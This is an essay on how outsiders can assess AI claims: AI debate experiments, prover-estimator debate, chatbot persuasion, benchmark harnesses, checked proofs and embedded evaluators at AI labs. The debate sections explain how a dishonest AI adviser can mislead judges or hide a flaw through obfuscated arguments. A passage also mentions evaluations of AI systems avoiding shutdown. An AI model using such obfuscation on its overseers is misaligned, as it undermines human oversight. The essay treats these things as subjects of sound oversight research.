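In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied Covid, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about Covid and 34 sceptics. These judges assessed factual claims about the disease, taken from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with scientific sources to cite. A session had three rounds and took about 11 minutes. Judges could ask questions in both consultancy and debate, so the main difference was that the adviser had an opponent in debate.

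In 448 consultancy sessions, judges were right 61.4% of the time before the session and 60.0% after it. In 448 debate sessions, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

Rahman and colleagues also report how often judges ended up right when the adviser was right and when it was wrong. Adding those figures gives the judges' sensitivity. In a debate, every judge hears one right adviser and one wrong one.

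| | Judge sided with a right adviser | Judge sided with a wrong adviser | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, before the conversation | 62% | 39% | 23 points |
| One adviser, after it | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Two advisers, before the debate | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| Two advisers, after it | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

Judges who met a single adviser moved towards its answer by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Asking questions did not make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the adviser argued against it. The judge gave up the right answer in 71 of those sessions.

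People with mainstream beliefs were easier to mislead than sceptics. They abandoned a correct answer in 46 of the 76 sessions in which a single adviser argued against it, while sceptics did so in 25 of 64. Perhaps people who generally accept scientific advice are more willing to believe anything that comes with citations. Mainstream judges were about 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was under 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

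Consultancy also made people's confidence misleading. Researchers can measure this with a Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence (as a fraction) and the outcome, which is 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so their confidence after questioning one adviser was less informative than a constant 50% would have been.

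The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, so the results are less certain than they would be if 896 different people had taken part. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might be better at defending a wrong answer or at exposing one.

### Statements about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues picked subjects on which most people had no settled opinion, such as 3D-printed organs and planets outside the solar system. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, and used Claude Opus 4.5 for all the advisers. Each adviser had three turns of at most 100 words. They analysed 507 human judgments across five conditions, including two main ones.

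| | People | Right before | Right after | Switched to the right answer | Switched to the wrong answer | Average confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 16 | 18 | rose from 57 to 73 |
| Two advisers | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 | rose from 58 to 68 |

More than 40% of the people who met one adviser changed their minds, but they were about as likely to change to the wrong answer as to the right one. They also became much more confident.

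The meaning of this result depends on whether those 80 people asked their own questions or only read a transcript. They almost certainly typed their own questions, although Carro and colleagues never say so outright. The researchers describe a judge who tries to draw out the correct answer by asking questions, and they ran the consultancy sessions on the same chat software as their live group discussions. The 92 people in the debate condition read a finished exchange and could not ask anything.

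Having a second adviser argue against the first seems to matter more than being able to ask questions. People who could question one adviser gained nothing, while people who only read an argument between two gained 16 points. Rahman's judges could ask questions in both conditions, and they also gained only from debate.

However, neither study measured how much the questions themselves helped, because neither had a group that read one adviser's case without asking anything. Wrong advisers might have persuaded even more people in such a group, which would mean that the questions did help.

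The gain from debate is also less certain than it looks. The debate group started with 38 right answers out of 92, fewer than guessing would usually produce, so it had more room to improve than the consultancy group. It finished with 53, a score that coin tossing would match or beat about 9% of the time. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a related matter. Their accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, which was also compatible with chance.

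Some of the statements are doubtful too. In one pair, the statement labelled true was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The one labelled false was that it paid for exploratory research into such aircraft but lost interest after deciding they were not viable. The American government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress withdrew the money in 1971, so a judge who chose the second statement was not plainly wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no specialist checked the statements.

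The transcript for this pair shows how an opponent can help. The rules required the adviser with the false statement to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Its opponent mentioned Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976. Many people remember Concorde once somebody mentions it, and they don't need to know about aviation to see that it counts against the first adviser. But this requirement also made lying harder than it is outside the laboratory, where a liar can choose a more plausible story.

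Judges who were confident after reading a debate were more often right. About 61% of everyone who had read a debate about their question answered correctly, excluding those who later discussed it with language models. Among those who put their confidence at 75 or more, 74% did. After the experiment, the researchers also grouped the judges' answers in threes and took a majority vote. The accuracy of these votes rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When people discussed a debate in small groups for a few minutes, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63% to 62%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

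### Language models as judges

If people find it hard to judge an adviser, developers might have one AI system judge another instead. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to eight language models, which answered the same questions before and after reading them.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
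| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, one of the three small models at the bottom of the table, was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Most of the larger models could already answer correctly, so a debate could not help them much. All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may do better.

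In another version, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to adopt either a true or a false general belief about the topic. After it questioned a single adviser, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. Like Rahman's human judges, it moved towards whatever answer the adviser was defending. Debate did not correct the false belief either, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8%.

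Rahman and colleagues got better results by instructing models to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about Covid would. After a debate these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for a model without such instructions. The models' training data probably included a good deal about Covid, so the judges' accuracy may reflect that information rather than how well they followed the debate.

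The assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie has some direct support. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and several of the same colleagues measured which side of an issue each model favoured, then found that the models were more persuasive when they argued for that side. But the questions were matters of opinion with no correct answer, so the result suggests that sincere arguments have an advantage, which doesn't help if a model sincerely believes something false.

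### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debate also works only if the honest adviser can find the mistake in a dishonest argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how this can fail, the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which had come up unplanned in experiments. A dishonest adviser breaks an argument into many parts, one of which must be false, but neither the judge nor the honest adviser can tell which.

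Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate the problem with prime numbers, and a small number shows how it works. Suppose an adviser says that 91 is prime, meaning that only 1 and 91 divide it exactly. If this were false, some number between 2 and 9 would divide it, because two divisors above 9 would multiply to at least 100. The adviser therefore splits the claim into four parts:

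- neither 2 nor 3 divides 91
- neither 4 nor 5 divides 91
- neither 6 nor 7 divides 91
- neither 8 nor 9 divides 91

The opponent has to name the part that is wrong, and the judge then checks only that part. This is easy here because 7 × 13 = 91, which makes the third part false.

A person can also discover that 91 is not prime without finding a divisor. For any odd prime *n*, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by *n* leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 cannot be prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13.

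If we replace 91 with a 600-digit product of two huge primes, a computer can still do the remainder test quickly, but nobody has published an efficient way to find the divisors. A widely used form of encryption depends on that difficulty. Both advisers know that the number isn't prime and that part of the argument must be false, but neither can say which part. If the dishonest adviser splits the range into ten parts, then twice more splits the part the opponent picks into ten, an opponent who guesses each time has one chance in 1,000 of ending up at the false part.

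In a dispute about a number, the opponent could at least show the judge the remainder test. An argument that a drug is safe might have 300 steps and no equivalent test. An honest adviser who is sure that the conclusion is wrong might be able to say only that the argument contains a mistake somewhere. A dishonest adviser could say the same about a sound argument, and the judge could not tell which adviser was honest. Interactive proofs avoid this difficulty, but only for claims that somebody can state exactly.

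### Letting the opponent be unsure

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. In *prover-estimator debate*, one AI system (the prover) makes an argument, and the other (the estimator) estimates how likely the parts of that argument are to be true.

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into a few smaller claims.
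2. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including the probability that they are all true together.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and the two systems continue until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge.
5. The prover earns points if the estimator's probability turns out to be wrong in the direction it predicted, and more points for bigger errors. Later rounds count for more.

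Suppose an argument has ten parts, exactly one is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator can reject the argument without locating the flaw by giving each part a 90% chance of being true but all ten together no chance. If the prover challenges one part, that part is probably true, so the 90% estimate is only 10 points too low and the prover earns little. A prover that relies on obfuscation will therefore tend to lose.

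Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under these rules an honest prover can win and a dishonest one loses on average, given certain assumptions, including that an honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim that might come up.

Another is *stability*, which means that small doubts about the parts must not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of being wrong. A smaller ρ therefore means a more stable argument.

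In a chain of ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 10% chance of being wrong, and with 30 steps that chance could be 30%. An argument from many independent pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. The majority would disappear only if a quarter of the favourable studies were mistaken, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

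If the prover can find only an unstable argument, it will lose even when its conclusion is true. The researchers accept this because the rules cannot distinguish sound unstable arguments from unsound ones. They suggest that computers could check long mathematical proofs separately. That seems reasonable for mathematics, but arguments in medicine and engineering often consist of a long chain of reasoning built on a large body of evidence.

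The method also has practical limits. The computing the estimator may need grows very quickly with the number of parts in each split. For *q* parts, the factor is *q* × 8^*q*, which is 128 for two parts and over ten billion for ten, so the prover can split an argument into only a few parts at a time. The proof also assumes the person judges the last small claim correctly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that systematic human errors remain a problem. They report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well people would judge those last claims.

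The paper's history shows how hard such arguments are to check. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because the authors had defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and repaired the proof. Someone without their training could have questioned the original authors at length without finding it.

### Everyday conversations with chatbots

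Most people who use a chatbot talk to one adviser with no opponent. Unlike the advisers in these experiments, the chatbot usually isn't defending an assigned answer, and on many subjects it is right far more than half the time. This makes it safer to believe, but leaves less to gain from questioning it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are right, and people accept 84% of the right answers and 63% of the wrong ones, as Rahman's judges did after questioning one adviser. About 96% of the answers they accept will be right, compared with 95% if they accepted everything. They will also reject about 170 answers, of which about 150 were right. People who knew how reliable the chatbot was would presumably reject fewer answers, but they would also accept more of its mistakes.

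The length of an explanation can also mislead people. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to sound less certain where the model's internal confidence was low, people judged the models' accuracy better and were better able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Users can't easily make this change themselves because they don't see the model's internal confidence.

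Chatbots can also be very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a language model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research. Participants who talked to a debater moved 8.3 points further towards the proposal than people who had chatted about something unrelated, and those who talked to a model moved 4.6 points further than those who talked to a debater. When 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour practice sessions with the same AI, they still moved participants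 4.1 points less than it did.

The model's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed it to a human pace, limiting it to roughly 50 words per message and delaying its replies by about a minute and a half. Normally it wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second. The restrictions also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, since the restrictions changed length, speed and content at once.

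Participants could say and ask whatever they wanted, but this hardly helped them notice false claims. Their sense that the AI had "lied or made things up" barely correlated with the share of its claims that were inaccurate (r = 0.05). They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Most policy questions have no single correct answer, so a person who changes her mind about one has not necessarily made a mistake. The researchers had also told the models to persuade. When they contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. But in the fourth experiment, the models also affected what people did with their money. Participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with a model raised donations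 by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

These findings make it harder to apply the debate experiments to everyday use. Carro's advisers could write only 100 words at a time, about a third of what an unrestricted model wrote in Hackenburg's experiments. Two advisers writing at full length might bury the one checkable fact that would help the judge. A user can still set up a debate by asking a second chatbot to argue against the first one's answer, and the evidence from Rahman and Carro suggests that this is more useful than asking the first one more questions. However, the judges in those studies always chose between two answers, one of which was supposed to be right, while the user's chatbots may both be wrong.

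## Outsiders who assess claims about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people to argue for what they believed about AI, whereas the advisers in the debate experiments had to defend the answers they were assigned. Eleven were specialists who feared that AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The other eleven were sceptics, including nine *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events months or a few years ahead. Few superforecasters know much about AI, so the project gave capable non-experts eight weeks to question specialists.

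The median superforecaster spent about 80 hours reading and arguing, and the median specialist about 31. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the median sceptic at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

Josh Rosenberg and his colleagues at the institute reported the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and considered why so little had changed. They did not think participants had been lazy or had misunderstood the other side. The two groups expected fairly similar things to happen before 2030, but disagreed more about later decades and about how the world works in general. Sceptics tended to think the world changes slowly and a forecast of extinction needs a great deal of proof. The worried participants tended to think someone should have to show that machines cleverer than people would be safe.

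The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent group such as METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that the answer to a question like this would on average narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

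Some of the gap came from the wording of the main question. The researchers also asked about the next thousand years, and counted very low well-being or a major fall in population as well as extinction. The medians were then 30% for sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Someone who had heard only the figures for 2100 could have discovered this by asking each side what harm it meant, and by when.

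The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted by Ethical Psychology, concluded that a lack of information could not explain the disagreement, because the participants had encountered so much new information and so many opposing arguments. He seems right that they did not lack arguments, but neither side could point to a record of similar forecasts that had come true or failed, and nobody will be able to check the participants' forecasts for decades. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of such collaborations.

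Researchers can check shorter-term forecasts sooner. The project followed a larger tournament that the institute held in 2022. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up found that the tournament's superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to AI test results that then happened. Specialists had given them about 25%, which was also wrong, but less so. These forecasts worked like seed questions and count somewhat against the superforecasters, though there were only a few and none was about extinction.

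### Two scores on the same day

A test result should be easier to check than a forecast for 2100. On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI-3 test published two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation used two *harnesses*, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what the model can keep between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed, preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves, and compressed long records so that the model could keep using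 them. The foundation tested Astra at several levels of "reasoning effort", the amount of work the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score in the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. TNW admits it made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

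An outsider could have discovered this by asking whether both models took the test under the same conditions. The question needs no knowledge of AI, and ARC Prize had already published the answer. The programmer Simon Willison noticed the difference when he read the foundation's page. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had drawn attention to the issue by describing a similar change to Sol's harness.

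The same question applies to other companies' claims. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, reported a score of 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official test. An outsider should also ask who ran the test and whether it used the same games, because ARC Prize's official figures come from games that it does not publish openly.

An outsider can also usefully ask what the percentage measures. The score depends partly on how many moves a model needs, so 62.7% does not mean that Astra finished 62.7% of the games. In the Provider Adapter harness, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. About 500 members of the public were tested to set that baseline, which for each level was the median number of moves among those who finished. Anyone can understand these answers, but they may surprise a reader who saw only the words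 "human parity".

An outsider needs a specialist's help to decide which score matters more. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It thinks an AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which supplies all the information needed. One could reply that a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would do badly too, and that most customers will use Astra with its usual memory features. To choose between these views, one has to know how much the preserved reasoning contributes to Astra's performance and whether it would help as much outside games. A specialist might also be able to explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

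An outsider also cannot easily judge what success at these games implies about other work. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### What a checked proof settles

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal programming language for mathematics. The author of a Lean proof writes out the claim and every step in the language, and Lean checks that each step follows from the ones before it. A non-mathematician can run the check, or rely on the many people who could have run it, without trusting OpenAI or understanding the proof.

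Lean's check shows that the formal statement is true, provided that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list. Somebody must still compare that statement with the headline. Suppose a headline announces a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The formal statement is that for every number *N* there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, with *q* − *p* at most 2. This allows *p* and *q* to be equal, so the statement establishes only that there are infinitely many primes.

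This statement allows *p* and *q* to be the same prime, so it follows directly from the fact that there is always a larger prime, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would accept a proof of the statement, but that proof would not support the headline.

Requiring *p* and *q* to be different does not fix the problem. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, it normally gives 0, so 11 − 17 comes out as 0. Any two different primes above *N* would then satisfy the statement if *q* is the smaller. A careful non-mathematician might spot the first mistake, but she would have to know how Lean treats subtraction to spot the second. Writing *q* = *p* + 2 avoids both. Research mathematics uses far more complicated definitions than "prime", and each one gives the author another chance to state something they did not intend.

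Readers can mistake an accurate claim about part of a problem for a claim to have solved all of it. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. It says that all the zeros of one kind lie on the line where a quantity called the real part is 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes one of OpenAI's claims as ruling out zeros where the real part is above 7/8. That would be an enormous advance, but it would not prove the hypothesis. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists a proof of the Hodge conjecture "for CM abelian varieties", and a reader who skips the last four words will think that OpenAI has claimed the whole conjecture. A non-mathematician can ask whether a result solves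 the famous problem or only part of it, and any mathematician in the field could answer.

She should also ask whether the particular result has a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have one. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

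The model's failure rate matters for judging the unchecked papers, but not for proofs that Lean has checked. In August, when OpenAI announced ten earlier results, Willison remarked that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success. In October, OpenAI said it had attempted about 4,000 problems. Suppose that a model correctly proves 300 of 4,000 problems, and that for 2% of the other 3,700 it produces a wrong proof that looks right. That makes 74 wrong proofs, or about one in five of the 374 that look right. If it had tried only 400 problems and proved the same 300, there would be two such wrong proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the failed problems too.

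The signs that mathematicians normally use to decide what to read were not much help here. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The physicists who ignored John Clapham's paper used similar clues about style and authorship, but a badly written paper by this model may contain a correct proof. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". This is also weak evidence, because ChatGPT was running an older model than the one that wrote the papers.

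Lean also cannot show whether a result is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described the August results as progress on long-standing open problems, and all ten had Lean proofs. Experts then told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. In 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems listed on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that "open" on that site meant only that Bloom didn't know a solution. Anyone could have asked him what he meant by the word. The model had found papers that already contained the answers.

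### Figures that a company produces about itself

Public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies like Anthropic. Outsiders usually can't check that evidence. For example, a company might say that its own model "led" 25% of its research in August, up from 1% in February, and disclose that its models also produced the ratings.

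An outsider who asks who measured the figure gains a reason to doubt it, because a model might give too much credit to work by similar models. But she can't learn from the answer how far off the figure is, or even in which direction.

She can get a little further by comparing the two months. Suppose the rater wrongly credits the model with a fixed share of the work that people lead. In February, people led nearly all the work and the rater credited the model with 1% of the total, so the error can't be much more than 1%. It can't account for the 25% in August unless something else changed, such as the rating model or the records it read. She could ask the company whether the same model rated both months, and whether people had independently rated a sample of the work. But to judge whether the model "led" a project, she would need to see the project and know enough about AI research to tell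 which decisions mattered.

She would also need to ask what the figure implies about speed. The model might lead a quarter of the work while people still do the parts that cause the delays, or it might lead projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. The same question applies to the published figures about AI's effect on Anthropic's research, because they measure different things.

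| Figure | What it measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 times | Increase in the amount of code | Anthropic |
| About 12 times | How much more productive employees felt with the best internal model | Employees, in informal polls |
| 1.9 times | How much faster test scores have risen since October 2025 than before | METR, using Anthropic's data |

The last two figures come from an assessment that METR published on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the employees' estimate as an average, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains why METR treated it as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and making individuals 12 times faster doesn't make the company 12 times faster. METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, partly because of its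 sample size and how it framed the questions.

An outsider can easily see that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, but here too specialists disagree about how much progress it represents. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to infer from the code figure how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers, but he warned that some of his colleagues rejected his assumptions.

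### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR's staff had far better access than any outsider who could only write to the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure might be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration.

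The estimate depends on choices that an outsider could hardly evaluate. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all companies it got 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Unreleased models made a large difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. That person might have reached this view even after asking sensible questions and receiving truthful answers about every public model. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, eleven weeks with internal data and staff changed the team's views more than eight weeks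 of argument had changed the superforecasters' views.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. A reader of the public report who knew nothing about AI could have asked how close to two the estimate was, but only Anthropic could have answered.

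In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers of the main assessment have to take much of it on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave the public judging METR itself, much as Hardwig's layperson has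 to judge the doctor.

METR passes some of the obvious tests of independence. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them. It has also published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including that the public report understated the acceleration. The finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast is harder to interpret, because it might have pleased investors while the company was preparing to sell shares.

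### Evaluators who stay

McCandlish says this work was separate from the broader promise that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made on 12 September that the company would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made the same commitment. Under terms that Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as the staff who assess risk, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They can't see customer data or privileged legal discussions, and they normally can't see the models' design. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can redact narrow categories of information agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive.

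Evaluators who stay long enough could acquire interactional expertise in the company's research, as Collins did with the physicists. They might learn things that rarely appear in documents, such as which test scores the researchers privately ignore or whose warnings colleagues take seriously. They could also hear about a problem before anyone has decided whether to report it, whereas a visitor with a list of questions learns only about the problems she thinks to ask about.

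An evaluator who stays becomes dependent on the company, however, because she may lose the access that makes her useful if she annoys it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers no. He argues that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss the government's examiners. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. He thinks the rules accountants follow would probably disqualify METR. But those ties may also be one reason its staff understand the companies so well.

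Money may matter more for other evaluators. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such arrangements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports from new ones.

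Rotating the evaluators inside the company would make them less dependent on it, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's unwritten knowledge from the start. An evaluator who leaves will also fall behind quickly. Collins's account of gravity gradients took years to go out of date, whereas Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

Evaluators can learn little from staff who are afraid to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and some worried the company would search their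 phones for messages to outsiders.
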